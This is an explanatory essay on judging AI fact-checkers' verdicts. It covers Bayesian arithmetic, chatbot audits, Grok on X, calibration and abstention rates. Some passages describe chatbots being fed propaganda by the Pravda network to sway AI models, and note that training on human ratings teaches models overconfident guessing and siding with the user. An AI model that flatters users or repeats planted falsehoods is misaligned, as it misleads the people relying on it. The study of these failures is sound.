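Suppose a gardener is right about 70% of yes-or-no medical claims and an AI is right about 85%, with independent errors. Out of 100 claims, the AI alone is right on 25.5 (85% of the 30 that the gardener gets wrong), and the gardener alone is right on 10.5 (15% of the 70 that the gardener gets right). They disagree on 36 claims, and the AI is right on about 71% of those. Now suppose that the gardener is right about 80% of claims about their own town and the AI about 60%. The AI alone is right on 12 claims and the gardener alone on 32, so the AI is right in only about 27% of disagreements. The gardener should therefore side with the AI about medicine but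 not about the town, and a general policy of trusting or distrusting AI would be wrong for one of the two subjects.

In practice errors overlap, since the gardener and the AI may have read the same bad article. This makes the better source even more likely to be right when the two disagree, because claims that both get wrong don't count as disagreements. If both are wrong on 10 of the 100 medical claims, instead of the 4.5 expected with independent errors, the AI is right in 80% of the disagreements.

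The 70% figure has to come from the gardener's general record, not from how sure they feel about the disputed claim. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that when you learn that an adviser disagrees, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been before thinking the issue through. Otherwise you could count each disagreement as probably the adviser's mistake and, after enough of them, conclude that you are the better judge without ever having checked an answer, which Elga calls absurd.

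He does let you consider the circumstances. If two friends split the bill for a modest dinner and one calculates $28 each while the other calculates $280, the first can reasonably trust their own sum, because an answer that strikes people as that absurd is usually wrong. But this depends on the subject. Although most adults can recognise an absurd restaurant bill, a true statement about quantum physics may sound just as absurd to a novice.

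Other circumstances only look informative. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined each car's photographs with its specifications. Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications. When the two conclusions agreed, these participants followed the advice more often, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether the conclusions agreed or not. Seeing the conclusions conflict did not change their decisions.

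*Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that people are unlikely to change their minds when correct AI advice contradicts them. It compared giving people AI advice with a procedure in which one person and the AI decide separately, and a second person breaks any tie. When the AI was right, the procedure reached the right answer 10.4 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice did. The procedure was no better at filtering out the AI's errors, but the AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains were larger than the losses. Someone who disagrees with a chatbot could copy the procedure by asking a friend who hasn't heard either answer.

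### Stakes and the cost of checking

The stakes affect what to do about a claim, but not how likely it is to be false. In *PA-User* (2026), a model of how people handle AI-generated content, simulated users accept, verify or discard each item depending on their trust, the stakes and how much effort they have left. The model sets the stakes, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.95 for medicine and 0.20 for simple explanations of everyday things. When nothing is at stake, the simulated user accepts everything.

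*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a rule for chains of AI agents that works just as well for a person. A check is worth making if it costs less than the loss from an error multiplied by the chance of an error and by the share of errors the check would catch.

If the ticket holder who read the newspaper report believes the AI and sets off, there is a 37.5% chance that they are wrong and waste four hours. If a call to the venue would catch 90% of such errors, it saves 240 × 0.375 × 0.9 = 81 minutes on average, so a five-minute call is well worth making. With the anonymous post, the chance of error is about 6% and the call saves 13.5 minutes on average, which justifies a five-minute call but not half an hour on hold. Any further check can only save time by catching errors that the call missed. Even with the newspaper report,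 those errors waste only 9 minutes on average, so after a quick check there is often little reason to make a slow one.

This assumes that the check is informative, which more extensive checking does not guarantee. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), which studied people using web search and chat, found no evidence that checking more extensively made them more likely to reach the correct answer, particularly on the harder tasks. A poor check can also lead someone to abandon a correct belief. And a check is not worth making if its result would not change what you do.

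Sometimes no good check is available, and suspending judgment is best. Suppose the ticket holder's friends are also going, and the ticket holder is deciding whether to tell them the cancellation story is false. A correct answer does some good, a wrong one does four times as much harm, and saying nothing does neither. The ticket holder should then call the story false only if the chance that it is false is above 80%, and call it true only if that chance is below 20%. That means speaking up at 94% and keeping quiet at 63%. In general, if a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a correct one does good, the chance of being right must exceed k/(k + 1) to justify giving an answer. The ticket holder can't suspend the decision about the drive in this way, because not deciding means staying at home.

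### The AI against the alternatives people have

A source that makes many mistakes can still be worth using if it is more accurate than the alternatives. Mizrahi, in an earlier argument against relying on expert opinion, asks whether you would trust a watch that was right 55% of the time, and expects the answer to be no. For a yes-or-no question, 55% is barely better than tossing a coin. But a watch can show 720 different times, so one that showed the exact minute 55% of the time would be far better than guessing, and whether to rely on it would depend on whether there was a better clock nearby. Similarly, someone checking a doubtful claim should compare the AI with whatever they would otherwise use, such as a search, a friend or a guess.

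*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 961 Americans. Those who read an AI-written verdict with its evidence judged 84.0% of claims correctly, against 73.2% for those who searched for themselves and 59.1% for those who read unrelated news. The researchers added the self-search group later, without random assignment, so the comparison with that group is less certain. The AI's summaries also included professional fact-checkers' ratings, which an AI doesn't have for a new rumour.

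Other experiments found that chatbots and search engines informed people about equally well. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), British participants researched political topics with one or the other. Both groups moved towards true claims and away from false ones to the same extent, and the chatbot users took 6–10% less time. The chatbots were older models without web search. *AI chatbots and political learning* (Taylor and Richey) found that ChatGPT users learned more about crime rates and vaccine safety than people with no internet, but not substantively more than people using Google.

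The AI's advantage may not carry over to later claims. Ten days later, Churina and colleagues gave participants new claims and no tools. The people who had read AI verdicts got 60.8% right, the same as those who had read unrelated news, while those who had searched for themselves got 77.1%. More than half of the self-search group had dropped out by then, compared with about 30% of the AI group, so the most diligent searchers may be overrepresented. Still, someone who expects to judge many similar claims has a reason to do some of the searching themselves, even if the AI would be more accurate on the current claim.

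### Doing without exact rates

The main objection to this arithmetic is that laypeople do not know the rates. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. When asked what else they wanted to know, some respondents asked how often it is wrong and which categories are more reliable. These are close to the numbers that the rule needs. Without them, some people check only when an answer looks suspicious, so they miss errors that look fine.

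But rough bounds are often enough. Suppose a user can say only that an AI's hit rate is somewhere between 60% and 95%, and its false-alarm rate between 2% and 15%. The likelihood ratio for "false" is then between 4 and 47.5, a very wide range, with these results:

| Suspicion before asking | After "false", at the lowest ratio | After "false", at the highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 32% |
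| 10% | 31% | 84% |
| 50% | 80% | 98% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.8% |

If the user thought the claim was at least 50% likely to be false before seeing the verdict, it is probably false whichever figures are right. If the user started at 1%, say because several news agencies reported the event independently, the claim is still probably true. The answer depends on the exact rates only if the user started at 10%, and in that case the user should check further or suspend judgment.

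Sometimes the false-alarm rate is all you need to know. If you start with a 10% suspicion that a claim is false, a "false" verdict from an AI with a false-alarm rate above about 11% can't raise that suspicion above 50%, even if the AI catches every false claim. GPT-5.2's false-alarm rate was above that threshold for both kinds of news in Lai's test. The gardener needs even less information to decide whom to believe in a disagreement, only who is better on the subject and not by how much. On yes-or-no questions, whoever is right more often overall is also right in more of the disagreements, however much the errors overlap.

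A user who doesn't know whether the AI is reliable can include that doubt in the calculation. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares several Bayesian models for judging a source of uncertain reliability. Suppose the ticket holder thinks it equally likely that the AI has the 75% and 5% rates or that it answers at random. When the AI rejects the newspaper report, the suspicion that the report is wrong rises from 10% to only about 20%, and the chance that the AI is the good one falls from 50% to about 19%, because a good AI would rarely reject such a report. These changes are reasonable if the newspaper deserves its reputation, but if it doesn't, the ticket holder will lose trust in a good AI for correctly rejecting a false report.

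## Checking the record: what audits and field data show

Past performance is the obvious source for even rough bounds on an AI's hit rate and false-alarm rate. Goldman uses the example of an eclipse to argue that novices can sometimes check an expert's answer later, even though they could not have worked it out themselves.

If an astronomer repeatedly predicts eclipses and they happen, onlookers can infer that the astronomer has some special way of knowing, even if they don't understand what it is. Similarly, most people can't diagnose a broken air conditioner, but they can tell whether it runs once the technician has finished.

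Goldman adds that such successes are unlikely to be luck, because the technician had countless possible treatments to choose from. A correct verdict on a claim is more likely to be luck when the only answers are "true" and "false". Someone who tosses a coin will get at least 8 out of 10 right about one time in 18, so it takes more than a few correct verdicts to show that an AI fact-checker is any good.

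### Which verdicts a novice can check later

Some claims, like the prediction of an eclipse, can later be checked by anyone. If an AI says that the rumour of a rail strike next Tuesday is false, passengers will find out on Tuesday. But the AI has to give its verdict before the answer is public, because asking a chatbot with web search about last month's strike mostly tests whether it can find news reports. Full Fact reduced this problem in the first round of its trial, which took place before its own articles were published.

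Most people will never be able to check other claims from their own knowledge, such as who ordered a missile strike, whether an official took a bribe or whether a chemical caused one patient's cancer. Many viral claims lie in between, and readers can check them only after a journalist has laid out the evidence, as with the Minab graves.

For claims like these, someone else has to supply the correct answers, as auditors do in the published audits of chatbots. Someone who relies on an audit is therefore still trusting an expert, the auditor. That is usually an improvement, since auditors put their names to their findings and often explain their methods. But Goldman's question about interests applies to auditors too. NewsGuard, which supplied the answers for some of the best-known audits, also offers AI companies a product for correcting their chatbots, as its editor Sadeghi (2025) mentions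 in *AI and Data Voids*. Public broadcasters, which ran another large audit, compete with chatbots for news audiences.

### How a good record can mislead

Even a complete and accurate public record can lead people astray. Huang, in *Track Records*, simulates a community of scientists who are trying to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each round goes like this:

1. Every scientist tosses the coin once and updates their estimate, some more carelessly than others.
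2. Everyone sees how well everyone else has predicted the tosses so far.
3. Each scientist picks the colleagues with the best records, anywhere from the top 5% to the top half, and learns their estimates but not the tosses they saw.
4. Each scientist mixes their own estimate with the average of those colleagues' estimates.

Huang ran the simulation 600 times. On average, the scientists ended up less accurate than in a version where they ignored one another's estimates, and the most trusted scientists were much less likely to be the most accurate. In the early rounds, some scientists had good records by luck, and the others adopted their mistakes.

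Once everyone believed nearly the same thing, it was no longer possible to tell good scientists from bad ones by their records. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and one scientist estimates 70% and another 72%. Huang scores each prediction as 1 − (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The better scientist's average score is higher by only 0.0004, so it would take thousands of tosses to tell the two apart.

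The most helpful change was having the scientists ignore the records until the 51st round, which greatly improved their accuracy. Letting half of them choose colleagues at random helped less. Huang contrasts these results with a more optimistic model by Bruner and Holman, in which trust builds up slowly.

Unlike a layperson choosing a chatbot, these scientists make their own observations and influence one another, but anyone who judges by a short record can mistake luck for skill. And if several chatbots rely on the same published fact-checks, their records will look alike, even if one would do far better on a claim that nobody has checked. Huang also mentions that an excellent scientist may have a poor record because they only attempt hard questions, whereas with chatbots, the auditor chooses how hard the questions are.

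### Audits that start from known falsehoods

In mid-July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested the six chatbots most used in the United States: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports that NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The testers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, outlets close to the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. The testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and all six chatbots rejected the premise.

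NPR counted an answer as a debunk if it began with a correct reply or a direct challenge to the premise, analysed the premise or its sources accurately at some point, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time. The other quarter includes muddled answers as well as complete failures. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a story about wounded Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which never published it. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Counting this as a failure seems right, because many people would have stopped reading by then.

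NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search, using a narrower definition of failure. An AI answer failed if it didn't challenge the false story at all, and a search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story uncritically. By this measure the chatbots did better than the search engines, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. This comparison is more useful than the overall score to someone who would otherwise have searched for the claim. It probably favors search engines slightly, because they pass with one good link, which the user still has to click.

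The audit is too small to rank the six chatbots. A chatbot with a true success rate of 75% could easily score anywhere from 60% to 90% on 30 questions by chance. The real uncertainty is larger because the questions come in pairs, each about a single story.

NewsGuard's successive audits also don't establish a trend, because the claims and the chatbots changed each time. In July 2024, ten leading models repeated the stories of one Russian operation 31.75% of the time. In January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), eleven chatbots repeated ten false claims more than 28% of the time. That July, the six chatbots in the NPR test failed about a quarter of the time, but this figure includes muddled answers. When auditors keep choosing new falsehoods, chatbots can also get much better at handling old ones without their scores changing.

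### Audits that ask ordinary questions

Full Fact has since published the first results from the benchmark it was developing. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The team marked the answers on five criteria:

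1. Factuality: whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
2. Transparency: whether the chatbot cites good sources and admits uncertainty.
3. Timeliness: whether the information is current.
4. Consistency: whether the same question gets materially the same answer on different days and in different wordings.
5. Civic responsibility: whether answers on democratically important questions are balanced and avoid amplifying misinformation.

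Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation about the more sensitive civic questions. But some presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. An audit that tests chatbots on foreign propaganda wouldn't find this sort of mistake, because a chatbot could reject every Russian story about Ukraine and still give someone in Scotland the English rules.

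Repeating the questions daily shows whether a chatbot's answer one day reliably predicts its answer the next, which a single test can't show. But the test covered only 22 questions, each answered up to 70 times, so the results can't show how the chatbots would do on most other subjects.

For an earlier and much broader study, the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in 14 languages. Almost half of the answers had at least one significant problem. According to DW, which took part, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major factual errors. On DW's own questions, 53% of answers had significant problems and 29% had problems with accuracy.

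The 20% figure is more relevant than "almost half" to someone who wants to know whether a claim is true, because an answer can credit the wrong newspaper and still be right. The study is more than a year old, so it can't show how often today's chatbots make such errors. Its finding that the same kinds of problems occurred in all 14 languages is still useful.

### What people ask on X

Field data show what users ask and which answers they get. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected English-language fact-checking requests that users on X made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. The newest version of their paper, from September 2026, counts 1,555,275 requests, as Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check? True!*. A version from February 2026 counted 1,671,841.

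For the newest version of the study, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. The researchers compared them with Grok-3, which agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. In the February version, which used 100 posts, the agreement rates were 54.5% for Grok, 57.7% for Perplexity and 64.0% for the fact-checkers, and the researchers concluded that both bots did significantly worse than the humans. The gap between Grok and the fact-checkers has shrunk from 9.5 points to 1.4, which is too small for 188 posts to show that either is better.

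Grok's 57.9% agreement with human fact-checkers is not its accuracy, because low agreement can partly reflect the humans' own errors. Suppose every rating is either "true" or "false" and everyone makes mistakes independently. Two fact-checkers who are each right 72% of the time will agree on about 60% of posts, because they are both right on 52% and both wrong on 8%. An AI that is right 68% of the time will agree with either of them on about 58%. If the AI and the humans instead make the same mistakes, their agreement makes both look more accurate than they are.

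Intermediate ratings complicate this further, since two raters may disagree only about whether a post is false or merely misleading. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. Each model had to predict which of six labels PolitiFact had chosen, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". A model that answers "False" when PolitiFact chose "Pants on Fire" has picked the wrong label, but a user who believed the model would still correctly reject the claim.

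Wack and Warren studied a later sample of 47,899 queries, from January and February 2026. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of the posts users had questioned, and rated 51.4% of them true. Only 8% of the verdicts published by 39 professional fact-checking organisations were "true", since these organisations mostly choose claims they suspect are false. If Grok's verdicts are roughly right, people who ask an AI about a post seem about as likely to be doubting something true as something false.

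About 90% of the queries Grok answered were about a stated fact, and only 5% were about whether an image or video was authentic. By contrast, 32 of the 39 major errors listed from Full Fact's earlier trial were about pictures or video. Full Fact listed these errors without saying how many questions it had asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate for images, let alone for the written claims that people on X mostly ask about.

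Comparing Grok with Community Notes has a similar limitation. Only 3.3% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample displayed a note. On those posts, the note typically appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok, which typically answered within a minute. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, also found little overlap between Grok and Community Notes in 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025, and that overlap was mainly on highly visible posts. Agreement with Community Notes therefore can't show how well Grok performs on the great majority of posts that users ask about.

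### Missing false alarms and changing products

Every story in the NPR test was false, so a chatbot that called every claim false would have passed easily. The test didn't measure the false-alarm rate, which is how often a chatbot calls true stories false. This is a serious omission because so many of the posts users question on X appear to be true. Suppose users ask about 1,000 posts, half of them true, and the AI catches 75% of the false ones. The NPR result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of either 5% or 30%. At 5%, the AI gives 400 verdicts of "false", and 94% of them are right. At 30%, it gives 525, and only 71% are right.

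Wack and Warren provide some indirect evidence about false alarms. They had one of Perplexity's models judge the central claims of 600 queried posts. When it reached an answer, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. If Perplexity were always right, these figures would give Grok a hit rate of about 83% and a false-alarm rate of about 18%, for a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. Perplexity isn't always right, and the calculation omits posts on which Grok gave a mixed verdict. Still, the 18% estimate is a reason not to assume that false alarms are rare.

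The way researchers select claims also affects the result. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) analysed a year of Grok's replies that mentioned Factnameh and found both accurate replies and failures to spot manipulated images. But replies that cite a fact-checker usually concern claims for which a fact-check already existed, so this sample probably makes Grok look better than it is on new rumours. Google made the opposite objection to the NPR test, saying that its questions were rare and unlike normal use. This is a fair reason not to treat three-quarters as an average for all questions. The objection matters less to someone who has just read one of these stories and wants to know if it is true.

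A record can also go out of date as soon as the auditor publishes it. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. Repeating the test now would give better scores even if neither company had become better at handling new falsehoods. To measure current performance, auditors need stories that the companies haven't seen.

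Two products with the same name can perform differently too. In the February version of their paper, Renault and colleagues found that versions of Grok for software developers agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. Google and OpenAI, however, complained that Full Fact's trial used developer versions, which they said were worse than their consumer products. There seems to be no general rule for inferring how one version will perform from the record of the other.

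New models are often at least as good as their predecessors on average, but not on every claim. This limits how far a user can apply to them Goldman's view that a novice may trust people whom a proven expert has trained. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the newest of the three Gemini models in Full Fact's trial, yet it was the only one listed as having mistaken footage of the 2020 market fire for AI-generated video. It made the same mistake again after Full Fact published its article.

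### Where reliable sources are scarce

AI fact-checkers do much better on some kinds of claims than others, and one of the main reasons seems to be how much reliable reporting is available. Sadeghi reports that almost all the leading chatbots correctly identified the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha as a Russian atrocity. News organisations had covered the massacre at length in many languages. The chatbots did worse on what Microsoft researchers call data voids, topics on which the available information is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic".

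In January 2025, Russian state media claimed that Jepp Hansen, a Danish pilot and F-16 instructor, had died in a strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. The Danish military denied that it had any such instructor, but several chatbots repeated the story as fact. There was little else to find online under that name, which had previously been associated only with an obscure 19th-century Danish emigrant.

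Propagandists can create such conditions deliberately. The Pravda network, about 150 websites run from Moscow, publishes tens of thousands of articles a week. Its aim is apparently more to influence search engines and AI models than to attract readers. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on the network's false claims, and the chatbots repeated them a third of the time. Two months later, some chatbots had stopped citing the network but still repeated Russian stories from other propaganda sites.

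NPR reports that Wack's research also found that AI tools present inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In the NPR test, Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in those that succeeded. One would expect this pattern if the sources caused the failures, but it doesn't show that they did, since the stories Claude failed to debunk may also have been harder to check.

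The language of the question matters for the same reason. NewsGuard tested chatbots in seven languages in January 2025 and found worse results in Russian, Chinese and Spanish. Other testers found chatbots especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages, where fewer reliable sources compete with them. NPR's test and the requests that Renault and colleagues collected were in English, but Bobek and colleagues found that most prompts sent to Grok were in other languages.

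Breaking news creates a temporary data void even in English. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examines 312 of Grok's replies about one AI-generated video of a destroyed airport. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of the replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute, so two people who asked the same question could get opposite answers. Grok began citing the note almost as soon as it appeared, and its replies became more accurate, although some still called the footage real.

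DFRLab also describes an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, which Grok called real in several replies. Grok relied on accurate reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN about Iranian strikes. Those reports confirmed that strikes had happened, but not that the video showed one. Accurate reporting on an event can make an AI more likely to believe fake images of it.

Grok didn't always guess when evidence was missing. DFRLab examined more than 170 of its replies to users who asked whether the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli asset living safely in Israel, and found that Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim.

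Gaps in reliable information could also grow if people come to rely on AI rather than checking for themselves. Indicator's *Grok is this true* describes research by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used the three months before Grok's launch on X to predict how active Community Notes would have been without it. Over the next three months, requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the prediction. If Grok caused the shortfall, it was reducing the supply of the kind of notes that had improved its answers about the airport. A record from a period with plenty of notes might then overstate how well Grok will do later.

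### How to match a record to a question

A user who has found a published test should compare it with their own question in four respects before borrowing any numbers from it:

1. Are the claims about the same subject and of the same kind? A test on foreign propaganda is a poor guide to the rules on voter ID.
2. When did the testing take place? The date on which the results came out may be much later, as with the requests from 2025 that Renault and colleagues analysed.
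3. Did the testers use the same product, including the same way of reaching it? The chatbot, the bot on X and the summary above the search results are separate products, even if one company makes all three.
4. Was the test in the language of the question?

If one of these doesn't match, the user can still use the record but should allow for a wider range of error rates. Breaking news, images and thinly reported topics need separate records. Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* similarly suggests that Grok may be right more often than wrong across many checks, but strongly advises against trusting it for a single check of fast-moving news or conflict imagery.

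Suppose someone in Mexico reads that Ukraine's government has bought a hotel in Cancún with foreign aid, and asks Copilot in Spanish whether it's true. The NPR test covered the same kind of story and included Copilot, but it was in English, and its published hit rate of three-quarters is an average across six chatbots. The reader might therefore assume a hit rate of 50–75%. NPR did not measure false alarms, so the reader might assume a rate of 5–20%. The likelihood ratio for a "false" verdict is between 2.5 and 15. If the reader initially thought the story was 50% likely to be false, a "false" verdict would raise that probability to between 71% and 94%, and a "true" verdict would lower it to between 21% and 38%.

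Now suppose the reader searches for the hotel's name and finds the story only on a few unfamiliar websites. This looks like a data void, in which the AI may have found nothing but the rumour itself. No audit has measured the hit and false-alarm rates in such cases, but if they were, say, only 20% and 5%, a "false" verdict would still raise the reader's suspicion that the story is false from 50% to 80%. A "true" verdict would lower it only to 46%, so the reader should hardly change their mind.

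## Reading the AI's confidence and testing it yourself

When no published test matches a question, a user can still ask the AI how sure it is. Most chatbots will answer with a percentage, but it is only useful if the user knows how often the AI is right when it gives that figure.

A source is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this with the example of a weather forecaster. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other percentage.

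### Measuring the gap

Suppose someone collects 300 verdicts from an AI, each with a stated confidence, and later learns which were right:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | +20 points |
| 70% | 100 | 65 | +5 points |
| 50% | 100 | 60 | −10 points |

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, define three common ways to turn such a table into one number. The calibration gap is the average confidence minus the share right, here 5 points. It looks small because the overconfidence in the first two rows and the underconfidence in the last partly cancel. The expected calibration error ignores the signs and averages the size of the gaps, which gives about 12 points.

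The third measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The verdicts at "90% sure" score (70 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.9²)/100 = 0.25, which is no better than if the AI had said "50% sure" every time. If it had said "70% sure" instead, it would have scored 0.21.

Someone who knows the table can still use this AI by reading "90% sure" as 70%. Suppose, as with the cancelled concert, that passing on a wrong answer does four times as much harm as passing on a right one does good. Speaking up is then worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 80%, so someone who knows the table will keep quiet. Someone who takes "90% sure" at face value will pass on all 100 verdicts, expecting to do 90 units of good and 40 of harm, but will actually do 70 units of good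 and 120 of harm.

The reader still has to apply the updating rule to the corrected figure. If half the tested claims were false, and 70% of the "false" verdicts at this confidence were right, the likelihood ratio is 70/30, or about 2.3. That raises a 10% suspicion that a claim is false to about 21%. Someone who trusted the AI's stated 90% would use a ratio of 9 and end up at 50%.

Knowing the size of the error doesn't help much if the AI reports the same confidence in every verdict. If it always reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, the user can't tell which verdicts to check.

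### How well confidence tracks accuracy

ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions needed careful calculation. Others were nearly impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 0.105. Guessing at random among the four options and saying "25% sure" would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, scored 0.367.

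The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a low score alone doesn't show that the percentages are right. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. A user who discounted every chatbot's confidence by the same amount would therefore make some chatbots' percentages less informative.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) found similar differences when several models read values from pictures of charts. GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time, and its average stated confidence was 98%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was just as confident but right only 84% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6-sol, but its average confidence was 89%.

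An AI's confidence seems to be least reliable on hard questions, where users need it most. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to resolve 87 open conjectures in geometry and to estimate its chances of success (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved 10%. Laypeople rarely need an AI to resolve a conjecture, but *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) also found that overconfidence was worst where models were often wrong and their internal probabilities were spread over several answers.

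Hedging isn't a much better guide. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), researchers made a model's answers sound uncertain where it had the least confidence, hoping that readers would discount the wrong ones. This worked no better than hedging every answer, because the models often had high confidence when they were wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that when a model states its confidence as a percentage, people may trust the precise number too much, even if it is accurate on average.

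### How often chatbots decline to answer

An AI can also show uncertainty by declining to answer. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Britain's Open Data Institute, concludes that models "hardly ever say 'I don't know'". The researchers used a language model to generate 22,066 questions and answers about public services from the British government's website, then put a sample of the questions to 11 models. The models declined to answer between 0% and 1.4% of them. These figures may be too high, because the software that detected refusals mistook about one ordinary answer in 150 for a refusal.

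Every question had an answer on the government's website, so a perfect model would never have declined, but these models made mistakes. According to the Open Data Institute, Qwen3-32B answered every question, and one of its answers to a pregnant woman was that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available. Llama 3.1 8B gave the wrong answer that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. Most answers were much better than these, which makes the bad ones harder to spot. The study counted an answer with a disclaimer as an answer, so it didn't measure how often the models hedged without declining.

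Newer models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, revised in October 2026, tests factual knowledge without web search. It measures how often a model gave a wrong answer, instead of declining or answering in part, when it failed to get a question right. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%. A low rate doesn't prove that a model knows much, since the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the test.

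For someone who has just received an answer, the more useful figure is how often the model is right when it answers. Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, 68%. Its net score, the share right minus the share wrong, was 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it failed to get right, so it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. When they gave a full answer, Carbon was right about 93% of the time and Fable about 76%. Carbon is therefore the better choice for someone who can easily look elsewhere when it leaves a question open, which it does more often than Fable.

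### Why training favours confident answers

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that models guess for the same reason students do in exams. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Companies that train models to score well on these tests are therefore training them to guess.

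Poor calibration seems to arise mainly in the later stages of training. A model first learns to predict text, and its predictions at this stage are often well calibrated. GPT-4's predictions on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated at this stage but became less so after reinforcement learning, in which a company rewards a model for giving answers the company prefers.

Human ratings often determine these rewards. Raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes evidence that they also prefer answers that agree with them. A model trained on such ratings can learn to sound sure and to side with the user, whether or not either is justified.

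Kalai and colleagues propose telling models to answer only if they are more than, say, 80% confident, and deducting 4 points for each wrong answer. This is the same threshold as in the concert example. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that confident errors aren't inevitable, since models can abstain when uncertain. Gemini 4 Argon's low rate of wrong answers supports this.

### How the wording of a question changes the answer

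Suppose a post says the town's swimming pool is closing for good. A neutral question would be "A post says the pool is closing for good. Is that true, false or unclear?" The leading question "Why is the pool closing for good?" assumes the claim is true. "I'm sure this is made up, but is the pool closing?" reveals what the user thinks.

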